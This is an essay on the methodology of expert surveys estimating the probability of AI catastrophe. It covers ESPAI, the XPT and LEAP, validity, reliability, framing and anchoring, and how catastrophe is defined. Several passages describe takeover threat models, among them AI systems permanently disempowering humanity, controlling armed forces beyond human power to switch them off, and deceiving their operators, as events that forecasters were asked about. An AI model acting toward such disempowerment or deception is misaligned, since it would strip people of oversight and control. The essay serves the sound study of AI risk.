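# Designing and judging expert surveys on the probability of AI catastrophe

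## What the surveys ask and what would make their answers valid

In expert surveys on AI catastrophe, AI researchers, other specialists or practised forecasters estimate, as a percentage, the probability that AI will kill humanity or permanently end humanity's control over its own future. Journalists, campaigners and legislators quote these estimates as measurements of expert belief, often alongside figures that individual researchers have given in interviews and posts. A common shorthand for any such number is p(doom).

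One researcher's personal estimate of the risk from AI became world news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to human goals, replied that he agreed: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News put the figure in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes the post in full, but its headline changes ">10%" to "10%", and its opening sentence adds a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in the post.

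On the same day, Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected other people's figures, from 99.99 per cent by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy to about 20 per cent by Elon Musk and 10 to 25 per cent by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some of these people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave a figure of 10 to 20 per cent, but he told CNN that August that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

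Surveys are better than a list of this kind because their organisers choose many people by a rule and ask them all the same question. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time inviting researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 20,000 people received the 2023 invitation and 2,778 answered. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median probability of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent on most versions of the question and never lower.

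The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, some were specialists in the risks under discussion and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-run predictions (Karger et al., *Forecasting existential risks*, 2023).

The same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025 and sends its members new questions every month. The panel has over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

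### Risk, belief and answer

People who quote these figures often confuse three quantities. The true risk is the chance that the catastrophe will happen. The belief is a respondent's degree of confidence that it will. The elicited probability is the number the respondent writes down. Someone may believe the risk is 3 per cent and write 5 because it is a rounder number, while the true risk could be 0.01 per cent or 40 per cent.

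A better questionnaire cannot make experts' beliefs about the risk more accurate, because that depends on what the experts know. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports the 2022 and 2023 waves of ESPAI, warns that its respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill. Survey designers are responsible for how closely experts' answers match their beliefs. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. This is one person's report, but it suggests that a confidential questionnaire could get answers that an interview would not.

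Psychologists call what a question is meant to measure its construct. Here the construct is a person's degree of belief that a specified AI catastrophe will happen. A survey could therefore measure the construct perfectly even if the experts were badly mistaken about the risk.

### What makes a measure valid

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote for psychologists who measure things that nobody can see, such as anxiety or intelligence. The most familiar way to check a test is to correlate people's scores with an independent measure of the outcome of interest, called the criterion. A university entrance test, for example, does well if high scorers later earn better grades. Cronbach and Meehl call this predictive validity when the criterion is measured later and concurrent validity when it is measured at the same time. They treat content validity separately,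 as the question of whether the items properly sample the subject matter. Construct validity is for cases where no criterion is good enough to settle whether the test is valid.

No instrument can directly measure what an expert believes about the probability of AI catastrophe, so survey answers can't be checked against those beliefs. The accuracy of the forecasts may also be impossible to check if a catastrophe happens, because there may be nobody left to score them.

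Cronbach and Meehl proposed writing down the laws that should connect the construct with other constructs and with things one can observe, and then testing them. They called this web of predictions a nomological, or "lawful", network (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). For belief in AI catastrophe, it might include the predictions that people who give higher probabilities also favour slower development, worry more about AI systems that deceive their operators, and lower their probabilities when they learn of a real advance in controlling such systems. Each prediction that holds is some evidence that the number reflects a belief. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few psychologists follow this 1955 advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

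The psychologist Samuel Messick later widened the idea. In his account, set out most fully in 1989, validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, and evidence can support one interpretation of a number but not another. For example, interpreting the ESPAI median to mean that most AI researchers do not regard the risk as negligible requires much weaker evidence than interpreting it to mean that the risk is 5 per cent. AI Impacts defends the survey mainly on the weaker claim. It says that the answers refute the assumption, which people had often made, that nobody working in AI was worried, and that readers should treat the forecasts themselves as rough estimates.

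Messick also named the two ways a measure can fail, and a single question can fail in both. Construct underrepresentation means the measure leaves out part of what it should cover. A question that counts only deaths has this fault if the construct includes disempowerment, a lasting loss of humanity's control over its future, since humans might lose control and survive. Construct-irrelevant variance means the answers also reflect something other than the construct. A respondent may pick 10 per cent because they like round numbers or because a high figure might encourage regulation, so two respondents with the same belief may give different answers.

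### Whether there is a belief to measure

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects most of this apparatus. It holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Correlations and networks may help an investigator find out whether these two conditions hold, but they do not make the test valid. *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* (McCullough, 2017) adds that when it is unclear whether the attribute exists, there may be nothing to measure.

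The question is whether an AI researcher already had a probability of AI catastrophe in mind before the questionnaire arrived. Giving an answer doesn't show that they did. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third of them offered an opinion on it.

ESPAI asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with options from "very little" (illustrated with "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal". Only 10.3 per cent chose "a great deal". Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample. AI Impacts uses this result to show that the headline figure did not come from worried people being especially likely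 to take the survey. It is good evidence for that, but less reassuring about whether the answers are valid. People who had hardly considered the subject can't have had a settled estimate to report, yet their median matched the whole sample's. They may have worked out a sensible estimate on the spot from what they knew of the technology, or 5 per cent may be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

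If respondents gave similar answers months apart, that would be some evidence that they held a real belief. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, LEAP panellists gave probabilities for AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10, the level of the rise of humans. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of those who answered both times stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. This is a lenient test, because a panel whose members wrote down something near 7 or 8 without much thought would also have passed it; the first-wave averages for experts, superforecasters and the public all lay between 7.18 and 7.86. The question also concerned AI's importance, good or bad, and a person can have a steady view of that without having a fixed view on catastrophe.

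In the XPT, four months of argument between specialists and superforecasters moved neither side much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). This suggests that their forecasts were not passing whims, although people also defend a number because they have already written it down.

Many respondents, then, probably have a rough belief about the probability, and few have a specific number in mind. A researcher may be sure that catastrophe is less likely than a coin landing heads and more likely than an asteroid strike next year, but have no more precise belief than that. Borsboom's first condition then holds loosely, since a belief exists, but it is a range. The respondent still has to enter one figure, and whatever is on the page can influence which. Answers of 0.1 and 20 per cent may therefore reflect different beliefs, while answers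 of 5 and 10 per cent may differ only because of the form.

### Reliability

A measure is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result. Reliability is necessary for validity, since a number that varies at random cannot reflect a steady belief, but it is not sufficient. In an invented example, five people with fixed beliefs about the probability of a catastrophe answer two questionnaires in March and again in September. Form A has tick boxes at 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent, and each person ticks the one nearest their belief. Form B has an open box where people write any number, somewhat carelessly.

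| Person | True belief | Form A, March | Form A, September | Form B, March | Form B, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 5% | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 4% | 5% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Form A is perfectly reliable, but its median is five times too high on both occasions. Form B is unreliable, as individual answers change by a factor of up to four, but its medians of 2 and 1 per cent are much closer to the true value. A larger sample would remove much of form B's error but none of form A's.

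The answers on form A correlate with the true beliefs at 0.98, because the one person with a high belief gives the one high answer. Form A would therefore be good enough for a psychologist who wanted only to pick out the most worried respondents. Most psychological tests are used for no more than that, so the usual validation statistics suit them. But when people quote a survey for its level, such as "5 per cent", the level must be right, and a correlation does not measure whether it is.

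### Evidence without an observable outcome

Several kinds of evidence remain when nobody can check the forecasts against the event. None of them is decisive.

Evidence about content comes from comparing a question's wording with the construct. Specialists can check whether the stated event covers every outcome the designer means and excludes the rest. ESPAI has a known weakness here because its items combine extinction with comparable disasters, and AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear which of these respondents had in mind.

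Designers can examine the response process by studying how people get from the question to a number. AI Impacts had test respondents say aloud, as they took the survey, what they thought the questions meant and how they were arriving at their answers, and then revised the questions. Such sessions catch misreadings well, but they are worse at showing why someone chose 5% rather than 2%, because the respondent may not know.

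Answers to related questions should obey the laws of probability. Nobody should give extinction a higher probability than "extinction or disempowerment", or a catastrophe within a hundred years a higher probability than a catastrophe at any time. The answers to ESPAI's questions about the arrival of very capable AI came close to failing a test of this type. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about when machines can do the same for every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

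Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the occupation question came after a series of items about particular jobs. The gap has appeared consistently, exceeding sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Agreement between different ways of eliciting the same belief is a similar kind of evidence. ESPAI respondents also estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come while they had worked in it. Simple extrapolation from those estimates gave a median of 19 years to go. The direct HLMI question had given 24 years and the occupation question 93, so two of the three methods roughly agreed. Agreement is most informative when the methods have different weaknesses, because two questions with the same bias will agree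 too.

Short-run accuracy is the nearest substitute for a criterion. The designer adds questions that will soon have answers and sees who answers them accurately. In spring 2026 LEAP's experts forecast the length of the longest software task an AI model would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median was 3.4 hours. By 8 May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months left in the year, so the forecast was very likely too low. This is direct evidence of how well the experts judge the pace of AI, but it is evidence about their probability of catastrophe only to the extent that both judgments depend on the same skill, which remains an assumption.

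### Framing and anchoring

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by presenting a question differently without changing its meaning. The standard way to detect one is a split-ballot experiment, which gives different versions of the question to random parts of a single sample. Comparing separate surveys is not enough, because they can differ in more than framing. For example, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster used different words, but the samples also differed, and "is moving too fast" does not mean quite the same as "should slow down", so we cannot tell from the five results how much of the spread is due to framing.

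ESPAI's timing questions include an experiment on question format. Let *F*(*t*) be a person's probability that machines will have reached some milestone within *t* years. Half the respondents received fixed years and gave probabilities, usually *F*(10), *F*(20) and *F*(50). The other half received fixed probabilities and gave the years at which *F* would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Anyone with a definite *F* in mind could answer both versions from the same curve. But in 2023 the 50 per cent point for HLMI was 34 years away in the fixed-years half and 17 years away in the other. The organisers assigned the versions at random, so the format must have caused most of this difference. In Borsboom's terms, something other than belief was driving the answers. We can't tell from the experiment which half came closer to what people thought. Averaging the two, as the published forecasts in effect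 do, is a reasonable compromise, though people's actual beliefs may not lie in between.

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number the person saw beforehand. In a classic demonstration published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. The shift was an error because the wheel carried no information about Africa.

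Anchors in a survey on AI risk, unlike the number on the wheel, usually carry some information. They can be the options on the form, the figures in an earlier question, or a number in the news. Anyone who answers such a survey after September 2026, for example, may well have 10 per cent in mind. AI Impacts describes an experiment by the XPT's organisers in which people saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. The examples may have pulled the answers down, as the wheel did. They may equally have reminded people how small a probability can be, in which case the lower numbers better reflect what they believe.

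## Defining the catastrophe

The surveys give probabilities for different events, although journalists quote them side by side as if the events were the same. Some surveys define catastrophe by deaths, some include a loss of control that might kill no one, and one includes a pleasant future that could have been far better.

### The events in the surveys

ESPAI has two kinds of question about catastrophe. In one, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the median for the worst outcome was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. Extinction is only an example, so each respondent decides what else counts as extremely bad.

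The other kind is about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", though the wording varies slightly between random groups of respondents. The disempowerment has to be comparable to extinction, but the question doesn't describe it, so respondents must work out for themselves what humans would have lost and how anyone could know that the loss was permanent.

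The XPT's organisers instead defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humans within five years, roughly 800 million people at the 2022 population, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 humans left alive. The threshold matters a good deal. For all causes together, the median expert gave catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 20 per cent and extinction 6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Neither definition covers a world in which AI systems permanently rule over eight billion living people.

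A smaller follow-up to the XPT, in April and May 2023, used a more elaborate definition. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and argument. The participants forecast an "existential catastrophe", meaning either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse was unrecoverable if it began before 2100 and, for at least a million years, kept the human population below 1 million or the world's yearly output below $1 trillion, about a hundredth of its present level. This is narrower than what philosophers usually mean by the term. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which also includes some dystopias where civilisation survives.

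*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" this century. The results cover 327 people who had recently published in the field. Of those who took a side, 36 per cent agreed or weakly agreed.

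That figure is the share of respondents who find such a catastrophe plausible, not how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent may call it plausible, and so may someone who puts it at 60. The threshold is also loose, because one respondent may expect a nuclear war to kill several hundred million people and another nearly everyone. Some respondents objected that the wording was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36 per cent understates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That is probably right, but these objectors were worried about a smaller disaster, so they cannot be counted among those who find a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible.

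Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, used the broadest definition of catastrophe. In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", first because of too little technical research on AI safety, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20 and 30 per cent respectively.

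The event in Bensinger's survey can happen without anyone dying. He told respondents to compare the actual future with one in which humanity had made a huge effort on safety, so a future in which civilisation does well for millions of years still counts if that effort would have made it vastly better. One respondent was unsure whether the question covered a great future that could have been greater or only a ruined one, and gave 20 per cent as a compromise. Another answered 50 per cent to the question about AI systems' behaviour, but added that their answer would be more like 15 per cent on the most plausible narrow reading.

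### Which events contain which

Four imagined futures, all of them caused by AI, show how far the definitions differ.

| Event in the question | Everyone dies | A fifth of humanity dies within a year, then society recovers | AI rules harshly and for ever, but kills nobody | People keep control and live well, but far below their potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT: extinction | Yes | No | No | No |
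| XPT: catastrophe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rosenberg and colleagues: existential catastrophe | Yes | No | No | No |
| ESPAI: extinction or similar disempowerment | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ESPAI: "extremely bad" | Yes | Unclear | Probably | No |
| Michael and colleagues: as bad as nuclear war | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Bensinger: far less value than possible | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

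The narrowest definition of catastrophe is literal extinction, with no human left alive. A broader one adds unrecoverable collapse. ESPAI's definition includes both and adds permanent disempowerment, and Bensinger's includes all of these and adds disappointing futures. The XPT's definition also includes extinction but only partly overlaps with ESPAI's. A plague that kills a fifth of humanity is a catastrophe under the XPT's definition but not ESPAI's, while a bloodless and permanent takeover is one under ESPAI's but not the XPT's.

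If event A cannot happen without event B also happening, a coherent person never gives A a higher probability than B. With the same deadline and the same list of causes, the answers should therefore rise, or at least not fall, in this order:

*P*(no humans left) ≤ *P*(extinction or unrecoverable collapse) ≤ *P*(extinction or similar disempowerment) ≤ *P*(far less value than possible)

*P*(no humans left) ≤ *P*(fewer than 5,000 left) ≤ *P*(more than 10 per cent die within five years)

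Two of these steps each depend on an assumption. Somebody who expects AI successors to lead splendid lives might think that humanity's end would only slightly reduce the value of the future, and could reasonably give Bensinger's event a lower probability than ESPAI's. The last step on the second line assumes that AI would end humanity by killing people and not, for example, by leaving them childless. The rules of probability don't determine whether ESPAI's event or the XPT's catastrophe is more likely. One person could coherently give them probabilities of 20 and 2 per cent, and another 2 and 20 per cent.

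Bensinger's medians were higher than ESPAI's usual 5 per cent, as the ordering predicts, by a factor of four to six. But he surveyed people who had chosen to work on AI risk, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the definition.

Rosenberg and colleagues provide better evidence because they had the same people forecast both existential catastrophe and a wider event by 2100. The wider event would occur if humanity went extinct, the population fell below half its 2023 level, or typical human well-being fell below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10. The sceptics' median rose about sixtyfold, from 0.12 per cent for existential catastrophe to 7.6 per cent for the wider event, while the worried group's rose from 20 to 35 per cent. The worried group's median was therefore more than 160 times as high as the sceptics' for existential catastrophe but less than 5 times as high for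 the wider event, though the gap in percentage points grew from 20 to 27.

With eleven people in each group, the exact figures mean little, but a sixtyfold change is hard to attribute to chance. It affected mainly the sceptics, who thought serious harm from AI by 2100 was unlikely but far more likely than an existential catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the medians were even closer for the next thousand years, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worried group. However, that comparison also changes the time span.

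### One number for two outcomes

ESPAI's phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers two outcomes, but respondents give a single probability that either will happen. Suppose one researcher puts extinction at 4.9 per cent and disempowerment without extinction at 0.1 per cent, while a colleague believes the reverse. Both answer 5 per cent, and nobody analysing those answers later can tell which outcome each researcher thinks more likely.

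A coherent respondent's probability of extinction cannot exceed their answer for the pair of outcomes, so if the median answer is 5 per cent, the median probability of extinction is at most 5 per cent. It could be 4 per cent or 0.01 per cent, because the answers set no lower limit. A headline that AI researchers see a 5 per cent chance of human extinction therefore presents the highest possible value as the estimate.

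The shortened wording first appears in the scientific paper. Grace and colleagues put these results under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", although the text beneath it gives the full wording. They also note that the answers were close to those for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined may have involved extinction or comparable disempowerment. The similar medians are weak support for this, since 5 per cent is a natural answer for many unlikely events. Even if the suggestion is correct, we still don't know how much of the probability respondents gave to extinction and how much to disempowerment.

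AI Impacts lists the problem among the survey's most serious limitations. It thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the answers, because a number of respondents wrote comments about similarly bad or disempowering outcomes short of extinction, and because AI researchers seem, anecdotally, to worry more about other things. AI Impacts gives no count of the comments, and people who write them may not be typical. But the comments do show that some respondents counted outcomes other than extinction, so "risk of extinction" is an unsafe summary of the answers.

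In 2023 some ESPAI respondents also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. The scenarios included AI systems with the wrong goals reducing people's role in decisions, and automation leaving most people economically powerless. The ratings can't be used to divide the 5 per cent among the scenarios, because people may rate a scenario as concerning if it is likely, if it would be terrible, or both.

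AI Impacts chose the wide wording because it was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. This is a good reason to include disempowerment, and the difference between disempowerment and extinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether AI deserves urgent attention.

Surveys should ask for separate probabilities of extinction and of disempowerment without extinction, because readers can add the two together but can't recover them from a total. The separate figures also matter for policy, since the precautions against an engineered virus have little in common with those against a slow transfer of authority to machines. AI Impacts raises the possibility that "extinction" and "disempowerment" bring different causes to mind. The main argument for a single question is that it takes less of the respondent's time, but a second question is worth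 the little time it adds because it makes clear which event each answer is about.

### The borderline cases

Humans might lose control so gradually that nobody could say when it happened. Some of the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues thought that people and AI might slowly merge, which would not fit the forecasting questions. The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

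Some participants did not regard such a displacement as bad. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good. A survey designer therefore has to choose between asking who is in control and asking how good the outcome is. One possible test of control is whether the AI systems in charge could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. This test does not require a date for when humans lose control, but an all-powerful AI would meet it even if it treated humans kindly.

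People might also give up control willingly. Under the same study's definition, it was not a catastrophe if all humans chose to become digital beings, even though biological humans would cease to exist. That covers a unanimous choice, but other cases seem likelier. A minority might refuse, or voters might hand decisions to an AI system and find twenty years later that they could not take them back. AI may also be the reason people consent. One of Bensinger's respondents counted a future as a catastrophe if AI moulded human preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfied them, although the people living in it would presumably say that they had chosen it.

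The wording also has to include or exclude human misuse of AI. ESPAI's main version, about "future AI advances", covers a terrorist who designs a virus with AI's help. Another version, about "human inability to control" AI systems, seems to exclude that case. Rosenberg and colleagues separated the routes to extinction by 2100. The worried group's medians were 0.5 per cent for deliberate misuse by humans, 12 per cent for an AI that meant to cause extinction, and 3 per cent for accidents and side effects. The sceptics' medians were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 per cent. Medians do not strictly add up, but as a rough guide, excluding misuse would remove about 3 per cent of the worried group's total and half of the sceptics'.

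AI may be one cause among several, so a definition also needs a rule for when to attribute a catastrophe to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues did so if more than 80 per cent of a panel of researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. This is a "but-for" test, like those used in courts. It could include too much, because by 2080 AI may play some part in every war, and a nuclear exchange might pass the test even if human generals took every decision. It could also miss some cases. If an AI-designed plague and an unrelated nuclear war struck in the same month, and either alone would have ended humanity, neither would pass. No panel could vote after an extinction, but forecasters can still apply the rule by imagining how one would vote.

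Some respondents to the item about nuclear war objected to the phrase "decisions made by AI". They argued that people are behind all of an AI system's decisions, because people choose its training data, design and uses. Someone with this view could disagree with the statement and still expect AI to play a central part in a disaster.

The number of survivors matters because some XPT forecasters thought extinction unlikely on the grounds that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. If 20,000 people survived but never recovered, that would be an existential catastrophe under Rosenberg and colleagues' definition, but not extinction under the XPT's. The XPT would count 4,000 survivors as extinction even if their descendants repopulated the Earth quickly enough to avoid an existential catastrophe as Rosenberg and colleagues define it.

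Precise thresholds help only if respondents understand them. One sceptic in the 2023 study raised their estimate from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, partly on noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220. They later lowered it to 0.2 per cent, after calculating that a world economy below $1 trillion implied the death of at least 85 per cent of humanity. Most survey respondents would not spend that long on the definition. Still, a definition needs some time limit. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects plain extinction as a definition of existential catastrophe, in part because humanity will inevitably die out eventually.

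### One vague question made into three

ESPAI's question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could become three questions with some shared rules. The date for all three is 31 December 2100. An outcome counts if the actions of AI systems, or people's use of AI, did more than anything else to bring it about, so deliberate misuse is included. People who freely chose to continue in digital form count as living humans. Respondents then give a probability for each of these outcomes:

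1. Extinction: fewer than 5,000 humans are alive.
2. Collapse: at least 5,000 but fewer than 1 million humans are alive, and the population has been below 1 million for the past ten years.
3. Disempowerment: at least 1 million humans are alive, and for the past ten years AI systems have controlled the armed forces and police of states that contain most of the world's people, with no human institution able to overrule them or switch them off. This counts even if people agreed to the arrangement at the start.

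An observer in 2101 could answer each question from facts about population and power. The outcomes cannot overlap, so the sum of their probabilities replaces the original single figure. A researcher who would have written 5 per cent might now give 0.5, 0.5 and 4 per cent, and nobody could report those answers as a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

The ten-year rule is a compromise, because no observer can check that a condition is permanent. It counts a period of AI rule that ends in 2110 but excludes one that began in 2095 and never ends. Spelling out three outcomes may also raise the total by reminding respondents of possibilities they would have overlooked. A designer can measure that effect with a split-ballot experiment that compares answers to the original question with the totals from the new ones.

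## Stating the time span and conditions

ESPAI's general question asks how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or comparable disempowerment. Respondents who understand this event in the same way must still decide how far ahead to look, and judge whether anyone will build very advanced AI, what that AI would be like, and whether governments and companies will act when things start to go wrong. Two people who agree about the technology's dangers can give different probabilities because they make different assumptions about these things.

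In their question about long-run effects, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist", but gave no date for its arrival or effects. Their general question has no date and no assumption about which AI will exist. The XPT's organisers set dates, the last of them 2100, and left forecasters to judge whether advanced AI would arrive by then. None of these questions specifies how governments will behave.

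### With and without the condition

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Let *C* be a catastrophe by 2100 and *H* the arrival of HLMI by 2100. The probability of catastrophe without any assumption is then

*P*(*C*) = *P*(*H*) × *P*(*C* given *H*) + *P*(not *H*) × *P*(*C* given not *H*)

Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has a 70 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 and would bring a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe if it did. If we ignore catastrophes without HLMI, the unconditional probability is 0.70 × 0.07, or 4.9 per cent. The researcher could therefore correctly report either 7 per cent, conditional on HLMI, or about 5 per cent overall. But weaker AI might also cause a catastrophe, for example by helping somebody make a virus. If the researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent if HLMI did not arrive, the unconditional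 probability would be 0.049 + 0.30 × 0.01, or 5.2 per cent.

Two people can also give the same unconditional figure while disagreeing about how dangerous HLMI would be, and this matters more to anyone who reads that figure. One may be certain that HLMI is coming and give it a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The other may give HLMI only a 10 per cent chance of arriving, but a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Both would put the unconditional probability of catastrophe at 5 per cent. If a breakthrough convinces them that HLMI is a few years away, the first will still say 5 per cent and the second will say nearly 50.

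Conditioning on the arrival of advanced AI changes estimates little when all respondents already expect it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent among worried specialists and 0.12 per cent among sceptics. Both groups put the chance of "powerful AI" by then at around 90 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Dividing by 0.9 to condition on powerful AI raises the medians to roughly 22 and 0.13 per cent, so almost all of the disagreement was about what would happen once such AI existed.

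ESPAI's conditional and general questions both had medians of 5 per cent in 2023. Those medians are consistent if most respondents thought HLMI was almost certain to arrive eventually. But 38 per cent of respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10 per cent chance when told to assume HLMI, while 47 per cent gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance on the general question. Removing the assumption should raise a person's answer only if they think catastrophe is more likely without HLMI than with it, which few can believe. The answer format is a more plausible cause of the difference, because the conditional question made people divide 100 per cent among five outcomes.

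Multiplying ESPAI's forecast for the arrival of HLMI by its figure for extremely bad outcomes would not give the probability of catastrophe by a given year. The arrival forecast is conditional on science continuing without major disruption. A world war would presumably violate that condition, and a worldwide ban on AI research might too. Respondents also had to estimate when HLMI would be feasible, not when anyone would adopt it.

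### The deadline

A person whose probabilities are consistent will never give a lower probability for a longer deadline, so AI Impacts can treat answers to the 100-year version of its question as a minimum for all time. How much the probability should rise depends on the person. If the researcher in the example above gives HLMI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 95 per cent chance of ever arriving, the same 7 per cent conditional probability gives unconditional probabilities of 2.8 per cent by 2050, 4.9 per cent by 2100 and 6.7 per cent with no deadline.

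This arithmetic assumes that any catastrophe follows HLMI before the deadline, and that HLMI is equally dangerous whenever it comes. Many people reject the second assumption because they expect later builders to know more about safety. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) estimated the risk by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the risk was far higher. But he also thought humanity's odds would be much better if human-level AI came after 2070, so "given HLMI by 2070" and "given HLMI at some point" are very different conditions for him.

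XPT participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by each of three dates. The table compares their median estimates with the probabilities implied by a constant yearly risk that starts in 2022 and reaches the same total by 2100.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Constant yearly risk | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
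| Constant yearly risk | 0.04% | 0.14% | 0.38% |

The specialists' figure for 2050 matches what a constant risk would give, but their figure for 2030 is about a fifteenth of what a constant risk would give. The superforecasters put even more of the risk late in the century. An analyst therefore can't use a formula to convert an answer for one date into an answer for another. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent within the next decade" is a much stronger claim than 10 per cent by 2100, and it can't be compared with an ESPAI answer that has no date.

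The sceptics also gave higher figures for a much longer period, but the increase is smaller than it first appears. They gave a 30 per cent chance of what 80,000 Hours calls "catastrophic" outcomes in the next thousand years, which is 250 times their 0.12 per cent for existential catastrophe by 2100. If the 30 per cent refers to something closer to the wider event, to which they gave 7.6 per cent by 2100, their median rose only about fourfold.

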